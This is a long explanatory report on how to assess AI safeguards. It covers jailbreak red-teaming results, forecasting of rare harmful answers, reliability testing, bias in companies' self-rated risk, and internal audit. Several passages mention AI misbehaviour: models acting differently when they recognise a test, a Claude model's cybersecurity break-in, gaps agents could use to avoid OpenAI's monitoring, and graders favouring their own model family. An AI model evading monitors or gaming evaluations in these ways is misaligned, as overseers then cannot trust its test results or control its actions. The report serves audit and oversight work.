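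Clymer and colleagues also assume that a public jailbreak would not change how many people try. This seems doubtful, since news of an easy method could well attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried. Expected harm is proportional to the number of attempts, so doubling the attempts would double the expected harm.

The red-teamers must be at least as capable as the attackers and want to succeed. An employee who owns shares in the company has a reason not to find a flaw that would delay a release. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend paying contractors a bonus for results, replacing those who do much worse than the others, and hiring nobody with a financial interest in the release.

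The method's most limiting assumption is about speed. Responding within a month doesn't help if a few answers are enough to cause the harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case as an open question. They call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. An auditor can still use it to compare safeguards and see which guesses the conclusion depends on, but shouldn't treat its output as a measured risk.

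### Anthropic's red-team evidence from May 2025

Anthropic released its first model with these stricter protections in the same month, without setting a numerical threshold. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that nobody could yet put a confident number on the risk of catastrophe. The company instead asked whether its safeguards put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. It assumed that an attacker would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and acknowledged that its assurance is weaker if an attacker needs less help than that.

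The largest test was a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four obtained acceptable answers to all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. People who already had seven answers still needed at least three more hours to get the eighth.

These figures show that a universal jailbreak took skilled people a lot of work. But one person who publishes a method can give it to everyone, so the success rate of four in 339, or 1.2%, doesn't measure the risk. If 10,000 similar people got past the first question and succeeded at the same rate, they would find almost 120 universal jailbreaks, and the fastest would probably take less than 33 hours.

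The successful attackers also got worse answers than an unprotected model gave. Averaged over the eight questions, their answers earned about 69% of the unprotected model's score for useful detail. Anthropic describes the unprotected model's score as consistently much higher, but on one question the attackers scored 4.8 and the unprotected model 4.4. The attackers could move on once they had a passing score, so they might have gotten more detail if they had kept trying.

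In a separate trial, Anthropic asked 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied one known jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. But with only eight people per group, a difference would have to be very large, about one and a half standard deviations, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

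Participants in the public challenge attacked only earlier filters. The filters Anthropic deployed were smaller and aimed for fewer false alarms, so they may have been easier to beat. Anthropic relied more on automated tests for the release candidate, which blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks collected from outside testers, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system.

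Thousands of hours of red-teaming found no universal jailbreak for that earlier system, even though it missed almost 7% of the stored attacks. The block rate on stored attacks therefore doesn't measure how well a system resists a determined search, and a new attack might still quickly get past a filter that blocks 99.7% of known ones.

Anthropic also pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, paying more for those that work more widely and give better answers. This programme and other red-teaming found several methods that could extract dangerous information, usually of much lower quality, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. If black-market buyers offered more than $26,000, a lack of reports would be weaker evidence that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

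To measure how well it could fix weaknesses in its safeguards, the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It trained a filter on variations of the older attacks, and the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

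Splitting the attacks by date is better than splitting them at random, because the filter is then tested on attacks that came after the ones it learned from. But the later attackers were working against the old filter and had no chance to adapt to the new one, so the twentyfold improvement probably overstates how long a repair would hold.

From all this, Anthropic expected that highly effective, public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would still allow 36 to 73 days a year. The figure is an expectation, not a measured rate.

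The most important news since then is the eleven-month gap in the filters on the human feedback platforms. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic had promised to inventory the places where its models run and check that the filters still protected them. It had also written that it would treat a period with a universal jailbreak as less serious than one in which its output filters were down and the model answered harmful requests. On those platforms, a person could have made harmful requests openly, without spending any time on a jailbreak. Even thorough red-teaming of the public product could not have revealed the gap.

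### From thousands of tests to millions of uses

Even without an adversary, a small test can't rule out many failures across a very large number of uses. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 tests in a random sample. By the zero-failure formula, the true failure rate could still be about three in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. To lower that limit to three failures, the company would have to run 100 million tests without a failure, as many tests as there are uses.

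Testers usually record only whether a model gave a harmful answer. But a model's answers vary, so it may comply with a request it refused earlier. To learn more from a small test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each request and studies how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

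Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst request |
|---|---|---|
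| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

In mathematical terms, Jones and colleagues give each request with probability p the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores in the test and the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line. The justification comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

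One study tested risk forecasts on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written requests for each. When it used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. In a broader comparison of forecasts for the single worst request, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures from the broader comparison describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

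The method underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with full answers, Jones and colleagues predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75% of the time.

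The forecasting method from Jones and colleagues can give an auditor an early warning even when a test finds no failures, but it doesn't justify a promise about 100 million uses. They tested forecasts over at most a 1,000-fold increase in scale, and going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses is a 10,000-fold increase. They also assumed that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. An attacker who changes approach after each refusal breaks that assumption, and the experiments on misuse included no such attackers.

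### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aircraft engineers faced the problem of scale long before AI companies did. Authorities required some aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed why testing alone can't establish that a program is that reliable.

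Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and the tester has no other information about it. If failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To expect the same chance of surviving a billion more, the tester would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

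The same formula gives sceptical estimates when applied to red-team results. In an earlier study of Anthropic's filters, 405 invited people spent over 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. With no other evidence, the formula would give the filters a 50% chance of surviving another 3,000 hours of similar attacks, and a 10% chance of surviving another 27,000. In the later public challenge, four people succeeded. The two exercises had different rules and questions, so the comparison doesn't prove the formula right, but it shows that a test in which nobody succeeds may be a poor guide to how filters will hold up against a larger group. The formula also assumes that attackers don't get better with practice.

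Fixing each failure that turns up brings diminishing returns. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units between the 40th and the 130th failure. This less than fourfold improvement took almost twelve times as much total testing. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them helps less. Jailbreak rewards probably follow a similar pattern, except that one rare flaw can do a lot of damage once somebody shares it.

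A company might point to its record instead. If it has released n versions of a filter and all of them were good enough, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next version will also be good enough at (n + 1)/(n + 2), for someone with no other information. After five good versions, that is about 86%. The company may have better reasons for confidence, such as a simpler design, but it has to show evidence for them.

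Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject almost two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They wrote that faster computers had made much larger tests possible, so other doubts had become more important, such as whether the test set-up and the judge of its results are reliable. In tests of AI safeguards, the grader may make mistakes, and running 100 million automated tests would only repeat them. Littlewood and Strigini also denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect.

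### When an estimate expires

A test result describes one model, with one set of filters, on one product, against the attacks known at the time. Companies change their models, filters and products, sometimes within weeks, and attackers change their methods.

A new model can make an old result too optimistic even if the filters are just as hard to beat. If the model is more capable, each answer that gets through helps an attacker more. In the invented example of the novices, an assistant that raised the chance of success from 5% to 10% would double the expected harm, even though the red team would report the same number of hours.

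Retraining a filter can also make it worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how bad it could be. A sensible first check is to rerun all the old attacks to see whether the filter has lost any of its earlier protection, and to run harmless requests to count false alarms. Finding any new weaknesses the change has introduced takes fresh red-teaming.

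New products and new kinds of access need their own tests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. The same model may have strict filters in a public app and weaker ones for approved laboratories, so a single score would hide the difference.

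A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the report's critical findings. The newer Claude models that identified a simulation before acting harmfully are an example. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and gives a harmful answer in 1% of those, but gives one in 5% of the cases it takes for real. The tests would show a rate of 1.8%, while the rate in real use would be 5%. An auditor can compare the tests in which the model mentions being tested with the others, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so she should also use requests that look as much like real traffic as possible.

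The table lists the main reasons to test again.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new or more capable model | How much harm a successful attack can do | Capability tests and red-teaming |
| A retrained filter | Recall and false alarms | Old attacks and harmless requests, then new red-teaming |
| A new product or type of access | Coverage and the effort an attacker needs | A traced request and red-teaming on that route |
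| A new public jailbreak or a leaked key | Effort and repair time | The same attack on every product |
| Signs that a model recognises tests | Every result that depends on its behaviour | Tests that look more like real use |

Companies and governments already use several of these triggers. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentions new access, such as letting customers train a model further, and outside discoveries, such as new ways around safeguards. Anthropic committed to reviewing its argument at least once a year and before releasing a substantially different model, a new product or a significantly new form of access. If it learns of a change that could seriously weaken the argument, a designated officer has 30 days to investigate and act.

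Thirty days is reasonable for a change in how experts think about the threat, but it would be far too long for a working public jailbreak. Anthropic says it can often adjust its filters within one to ten days. It is less clear whether routine retraining would trigger a full review before release, because the company's list of occasions for one does not mention it. A company that retrains its filters every month could therefore have replaced them eleven times before the next annual review. It could make such gaps visible by publishing the model and filter versions beside every result, with the date of the last human red-teaming.

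## How self-assessed ratings bias the estimate, and how re-testing corrects them

AI companies usually test their own safeguards, grade the results and choose a rating such as "effective" or "low risk". Readers can use the date and version number beside a result to identify the system tested, but not to judge how generously the company graded it.

Chance errors matter less as the number of ratings grows, because some are too high and others too low. A *bias* is an error that goes in the same direction each time, so it doesn't average out. If 120 managers each rate their own control a little too kindly, the company's overall pass rate will be too high. Confidence bounds don't account for bias, so they can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

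### Where the bias comes from

A grader can be lenient without being dishonest. Suppose 80 of a company's 120 controls clearly work, 16 clearly don't, and 24 are borderline, such as an approval that a busy manager usually reads before signing. A strict grader would report that 67% of the controls work, and a generous one would report 87%. Leniency always makes the remaining risk look lower than it is.

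A company's choice of what to test can make its rating too favourable or too harsh, as can an auditor's choice of controls by judgement. More often the rating is too favourable, because the company tests what is easy to test.

A company also chooses the denominator, the total it divides by. Suppose a monitor checked 900 of 1,000 agent sessions, and 80 of the unchecked ones ran on experimental machines. The company can report 90% coverage, or it can leave out the experimental machines and report 900 of 920, which is about 98%. Both figures are correct. A denominator can also make a company look worse, but the company then has a good reason to choose a different one.

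Vague scales are also a problem because nobody can show that a rating of "very low" is wrong. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered eight specific ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. If "very low" meant a chance below 1%, and each of the eight had an independent chance of 0.9%, the chance of at least one would be about 7%, which few people would call very low. Without numbers, readers can't do this calculation, and the same words can make a risk seem too low to some readers and too high to others.

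Finally, staff may be under pressure to reach a convenient answer or a quick one. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* relays a 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI cut that model's safety testing to a week. Members of the safety team said they felt pressed to meet the launch date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. A deadline can bias a rating even if every tester is honest. A team that has time for only 75 tests instead of 300 may still truthfully write "no failures found", but at 95% confidence the failure rate could be as high as 3.9% instead of 1%.

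A more recent complaint comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches and resigned in October 2026. According to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson thinks that the companies aren't nearly careful enough and that new rules won't help much without a better safety culture. His account is a reason to check OpenAI's ratings, though it doesn't show that any particular one was wrong.

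### Anthropic's two changed ratings

Anthropic changed two of its risk ratings in August 2026. It raised its current rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also restated its February rating for chemical and biological weapons, having called the risk "very low" then but now thinking it was "low" at the time. A post on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), specifies that the restated rating was for non-novel weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. The Next Web also links the restatement to the missing filters on the human feedback platforms. Clubic words the restated rating as "low but not negligible".

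The restatement corrected a factual error in the February assessment, which had overlooked those platforms. The misalignment rating changed for a less definite reason. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. thezvi agrees with the more cautious rating and points out that Anthropic had rated one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", so the total risk could hardly be lower than that.

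The February misalignment rating of "very low" was also based on an incomplete record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the January 2026 break-in by a Claude model only in August, so the rating could not have reflected it.

The ratings are also hard to follow over time, because without a number beside each one, readers can't easily tell a change in wording from a change in risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and it is unclear whether that is higher than a plain "very low". The headings changed too. Anthropic's February report discussed the threat under "Sabotage", and its August report under "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

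Anthropic also changed the threshold it uses to assess its own models for novel weapons risk. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. thezvi considers the new wording a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. He also wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a company is about to run into it. An auditor could ask for each model to be rated under both wordings for a year, so readers can see how much of any change in the ratings comes from the new definition.

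None of this proves that Anthropic's ratings are too low. Both changes made the company look riskier, which commercial pressure would not produce. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the METR reviewers who examined the misalignment section in October questioned its method but agreed that the risk was low.

### A survey that left little room for alarm

Anthropic's February report also rated the risk from *automated R&D*, in which AI takes over research and speeds up dangerous progress. Although this rating is of a risk rather than a safeguard, a company that asked its engineers how well its filters worked could easily make the same mistakes.

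Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, so the survey could not support a rating of "very low".

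The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Employees could see from the first line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the label above the main question mentioned abilities "we don't expect to see". METR treats this as a minor issue, but it would tend to make the model look less capable.

Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But following up only with people who gave alarming answers creates a bias, even if the follow-up is friendly.

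Suppose four of 16 employees believe that a model meets a threshold and 12 don't, and a quarter of each group ticks the wrong box by accident. Three believers and three of the others then answer yes. The company talks to these six and corrects the three mistaken answers, which leaves a count of three. The corrections are accurate, but the count is still one too low, because the company didn't talk to the believer who ticked "no" by accident.

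METR wrote two versions of its review and shared both with Anthropic on 27 April 2026. The original covers the risk report as METR received it, and the updated version assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections. The main difference concerns one of the five employees, who never directly answered the question. Anthropic counted this missing answer as a no when it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR lists this in the original as a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but leaves it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to fix it. METR recommends that readers use the original.

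Both versions conclude that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to show that the risk was very low. They still agree that the risk was very low, because METR had done its own evaluation of the model and months of public use had brought no credible reports of the model automating a scientific field. The rating was therefore probably right.

METR's doubts about asking staff come partly from a trial it published in 2025, in which 16 experienced programmers did some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They believed the tools had cut their working time by about 20%, but the tools had made the tasks take 19% longer. Both the models and the way people use them have changed a lot since then, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools. It does show that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

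The survey's question was also too narrow to capture the risk. METR argues that AI could speed up progress enormously without replacing researchers completely, for example if it ran every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thinks this is probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it.

METR recommends adding an answer such as "below 1%" to the survey or letting employees write any percentage. It also recommends more respondents and neutral wording. These changes take almost no effort, and a company could make them before it asks anyone about a safeguard.

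METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covered that section of the August report, this time using extensive non-public data. METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to three times, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with METR's estimate. But if a company has to act once the pace of progress doubles, METR's range includes values above and below that threshold,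 so the rating depends largely on who gets the benefit of the doubt.

### Two coverage figures for OpenAI's agents

In early 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly from custom or local set-ups. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an outside estimate, published in October, that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring. That leaves about 6% to 25% ineligible, at least 60 times the share OpenAI had given.

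This looks like a contradiction, but the two figures measure different things.

| | OpenAI's statement | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Early 2026 | On and before 21 July 2026 |
| Traffic | Internal coding agents | Internal AI agents |
| Models | No minimum stated | At least as powerful as GPT-5.5 |
| Measure | Outside monitoring coverage | Not eligible for monitoring |

The dates come from Rein and Kaufman's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). They studied the system for three weeks from 21 July and did not evaluate changes OpenAI was already making. When OpenAI made its earlier statement, its monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI described as one of its most powerful models. Much of the traffic in the later estimate therefore probably came from models that weren't yet in wide use.

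Both figures could have been true on the same day. Suppose coding agents produced 70% of all agent traffic and other agents produced 30%, and monitoring missed 0.1% of the coding agents' traffic and 60% of the other agents' traffic. Monitoring would then miss about 18% of all agent traffic.

OpenAI's figure could have been accurate, but anyone who still relied on it in July would have greatly overestimated how well the most capable agents were monitored, and gaps in monitoring those agents could do the most harm. "Eligible" also doesn't mean "monitored", so the share that a monitor actually checked may have been lower than 75% to 94%. Rein and Kaufman also found weaknesses that agents could in principle have used to avoid monitoring, and OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards.

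A company could prevent this confusion by publishing each coverage figure with its numerator, denominator, date and a list of exclusions. If coverage fell from 99.9% to 80%, an auditor could then check whether the monitoring got worse or the company started counting more agents.

### Grades based on what companies disclose

Outside organisations also rate AI companies, often using material that the companies provide. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and whistleblower protection. The institute gathered public documents and sent each company a survey. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek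 and Mistral failed.

Five of the nine companies answered the survey, and all five scored higher than the four that did not. The lowest scorer that answered, Z.ai, only barely beat the highest scorer that didn't, Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 points to 0.87. Still, a split this clean would happen by chance only once in 126 times. Perhaps more careful companies are more willing to answer. Answering may also raise a company's grade, because it gives the reviewers more evidence and because engagement with the survey is one of the 37 indicators. We can't tell from the published averages how much each explanation contributes.

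A bigger problem is that reviewers can't grade failures they don't know about. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, so Anthropic's C+ doesn't reflect that gap. Anthropic could lose points for the disclosure in the next edition, while a company that never looked for such a gap would lose none. An index can therefore discourage companies from disclosing failures even if it rewards them for being open about their policies.

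The reviewers' own views might also make their grades stricter than another panel's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. That is a fair point about filters, but it doesn't explain why a company would leave a survey unanswered.

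The index is a reasonable guide to what companies promise and disclose, and it includes some independent tests of model behavior, such as Stanford's HELM safety benchmark. But none of its 37 indicators measures how much harmful use a company's filters or monitors catch, so an auditor can't use Anthropic's C+ to estimate how well its safeguards work.

### Models that grade their maker's work

For its August report, Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew. The model could search internal Slack channels, documents and code, and its review took 24 minutes. It first noted its conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and then called the section candid and largely faithful to what Anthropic believed internally.

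It also made criticisms, which Anthropic published. It said one part was more reassuring than the full record supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed. It objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident from the public version when it could have kept a less specific description. It also revealed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said some would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

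The review was useful because it told readers about problems that the draft had played down. No human reviewer could have searched so much material in 24 minutes. But Anthropic trained the model that did the review, so the model's praise is weak evidence, as is its failure to find anything worse. The review also covered only the misalignment section, so it did not check the chemical and biological section, where Anthropic had to correct its February rating.

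In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models grading summaries of news articles tended to prefer their own, even when people considered the alternatives equally good. The better a model could recognise its own writing, the stronger this *self-preference* was. This gives some reason for caution about self-assessed ratings, though the experiment didn't test whether a model also rates a risk report about its own family of models too favourably.

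An auditor can look for self-preference by having models from two companies grade the same answers. Here are some invented results.

| | Answers by model A | Answers by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked harmful by grader A | 4% | 9% |
| Marked harmful by grader B | 7% | 8% |

Grader A finds three percentage points less harm than grader B in answers from its own model family, but one point more in answers from the other family. A grader that was simply more lenient would find less harm in both columns, so this four-point difference suggests that at least one grader favours its own family. The table doesn't show which. To find out, people would have to grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

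The auditor can test a reviewing model too. She could remove 20 important facts that appear in the company's records from a draft report, then give the draft to the model. If the model finds 14 of the omissions, its recall is 70% for omissions of that kind. Without such a test, a reader who learns that the model made a few criticisms can't tell how many problems it missed.

### Re-testing a sample of the self-ratings

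An auditor can re-test some of the safeguards a company has rated and use the results to correct for errors in the rest of the ratings. Statisticians call this *double sampling*. In 1970, Aaron Tenenbein worked out a version for yes-or-no data in which the cheaper of two measurements makes mistakes. Here, the cheaper measurement is the company's self-rating and the more expensive one is the auditor's own test.

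In an invented example, a company rates 108 of its 120 controls (90%) as effective. The auditor randomly picks 30 of those 108 and confirms that 24 are effective. She also picks six of the 12 controls the company rated as not effective and finds that one is effective.

| Company's rating | Controls | Re-tested | Found effective | Estimated effective in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 108 | 30 | 24 (80%) | 86.4 |
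| Not effective | 12 | 6 | 1 (17%) | 2.0 |
| All | 120 | 36 | 25 | 88.4 |

The corrected estimate is that 88.4 of the 120 controls work, or 73.7%. The company probably rated about 22 failing controls as effective and two working ones as not effective. Pooling the two samples would give 25 out of 36, or 69%, which is too low because the auditor tested a larger share of the controls rated not effective.

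The auditor also tests the controls that the company admits are broken, because testing only the 108 rated as working could reveal only mistakes in the company's favour. Anthropic's follow-up questions were similarly one-sided, since they could find only mistakes in the alarming direction. Testing both groups also shows whether the managers' ratings mean anything. If both groups had passed at the same rate, the ratings would have been no better than chance.

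She still has to allow for chance in her two samples. For a group of N controls of which she tests n and finds a share p effective, the variance of the estimated number of effective controls is approximately

N² · (1 − n/N) · p · (1 − p) / (n − 1)

The factor 1 − n/N shrinks the variance because she has already tested part of the group. The variance is 46.5 for the larger group and 2.0 for the smaller one. The square root of their sum, 48.5, is about 7.0 controls. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 13.6 controls, or 11.4 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 62% and 85%. If she only wants a lower limit, she can say with 95% confidence that at least about 64% of the controls work.

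This approximation is rough, particularly for the smaller group, which had only six tests. But even if all six of that group's untested controls worked, the estimate would rise by only about four points. The company's figure of 90% is above the whole range.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 108 controls with good ratings, so more tests would help most there. Testing the other six of the 12 would cut the margin only from 11.4 to 11.1 points. If the pass rate stayed the same, six more tests in the larger group would cut it to about 10.0, and 30 more to about 6.5.

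The self-ratings save the auditor a little work. If she had ignored them and drawn all her controls at random from the 120, she would have needed about 40 tests instead of 36 for the same margin of error. More accurate ratings would have saved her more tests. A company that rates itself honestly therefore reduces the number of tests its auditor needs, as long as the auditor still checks the ratings.

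### Keeping the correction honest

The company has to submit all its ratings before it learns which controls the auditor will test. Suppose it gets the list a week early and repairs three of the six failing controls among the 30. The auditor then confirms 27 and extrapolates that result to dozens of controls that nobody touched. Her estimate rises from 74% to 83%, although the company has improved only three of its 120 controls.

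She and the company must also mean the same thing by "effective". If managers rated how well a control was designed and she tests whether staff followed it, the difference between their results doesn't measure the managers' leniency. The ratings and her tests must cover the same period too, because a control that worked in March can have failed by September. Before testing, she should write down the definition and the period, and ask the managers to confirm that they used both.

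The correction may not hold the next year, because managers may have become more lenient. Suppose the controls don't change, but the company now rates 114 of the 120 as effective. Applying last year's pass rates of 80% and 17% gives 76.8%, an apparent improvement of three points that comes entirely from more lenient ratings. The auditor therefore needs at least a small new sample every year. She should also check whose ratings were wrong. If one department rated 40 controls and most of those it rated effective fail re-testing, the company may have a problem with one manager rather than with its controls in general.

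An auditor can't re-test a rating such as "low" for catastrophic risk in this way, because there is only one rating and there may be no catastrophe to compare it with. But she can re-test the evidence behind it, such as a coverage figure or a survey answer. She can also give the same evidence to several people who haven't seen the company's rating and ask each for a probability. If their answers range from 0.1% to 5%, the company should publish that range next to its rating.

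## Internal audit inside an AI company

Anyone who re-tests a company's ratings of its own controls has to be able to see all the records, test any control without warning and report a bad result without risking their job. Outsiders rarely get that much access, and the managers who gave the ratings have too strong an interest in confirming them. Banks and listed companies give this work to an internal audit team, whose members are usually employees but answer to the board of directors.

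### A team that answers to the board

Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team, independent of executives, that judges whether the company's risk management works. People often use the term more broadly, for any check that a company runs on itself. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but most directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit, or chief audit executive, tells it how far to trust that report.

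Schuett places the team in the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide work on risk. The people who build and sell products manage the risks they create, specialists such as compliance staff help and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups without doing either group's work. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team would count as internal audit in this sense only if it reported to the board and stayed out of the work it reviews.

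The profession's rules are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which took effect on 9 January 2025, according to *New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), a guide from the accounting firm Grant Thornton. The board approves the audit team's charter, plan and budget, and must authorise the appointment or removal of the chief audit executive. It also meets the chief audit executive without other executives present, ideally every quarter. The audit team needs unrestricted access to the records, staff and premises that its work requires, and managers who are slow to hand over information are interfering with the audit.

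Executives still have some influence over the chief audit executive. She often reports to a member of management on day-to-day matters, ideally the chief executive, because that gives her the standing to challenge other managers. The board has to give its views on her pay but does not have to set it.

Findings go to both the managers and the board. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors need evidence of a repair before they close a finding, so a manager's email saying the problem is fixed isn't enough.

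Schuett proposes that an AI company's internal audit team check whether staff follow the company's safety framework, the document that describes how it will handle catastrophic risks. In such a framework, the company may promise to pause development if its safeguards are too weak. A pause would be very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents. An auditor at Anthropic could also have asked for the promised inventory of places where its models run and compared it with the company's payments to contractors.

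He also suggests the team could take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, but whose boss wants to release it, could talk to an auditor without sending secrets outside the company. The auditor could then go straight to the board.

### What to audit, who does it, how often and with what access

Schuett left open how a company should set up such a team. Gomez and colleagues compare the options, starting with what to audit. They distinguish risks in the model, the systems around it and the company's governance.

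| Level | Example of a question | How soon the answer goes out of date | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the filter block harmful answers when people try to get past it? | Soon, because models and jailbreaks change | Theft of the weights |
| System | Do alerts reach someone who can act on them? | Later | How often jailbreaks succeed |
| Governance | Can the people responsible for safety stop a release? | Latest | Whether the technical controls work |

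Governance audits cost the least because they mostly involve interviewing people and reading documents, but they can miss serious technical failures. The credit-reporting company Equifax had a risk register and written incident procedures, yet in 2017 it left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. So a company that wants to know whether its filter works still needs the more expensive model-level audit.

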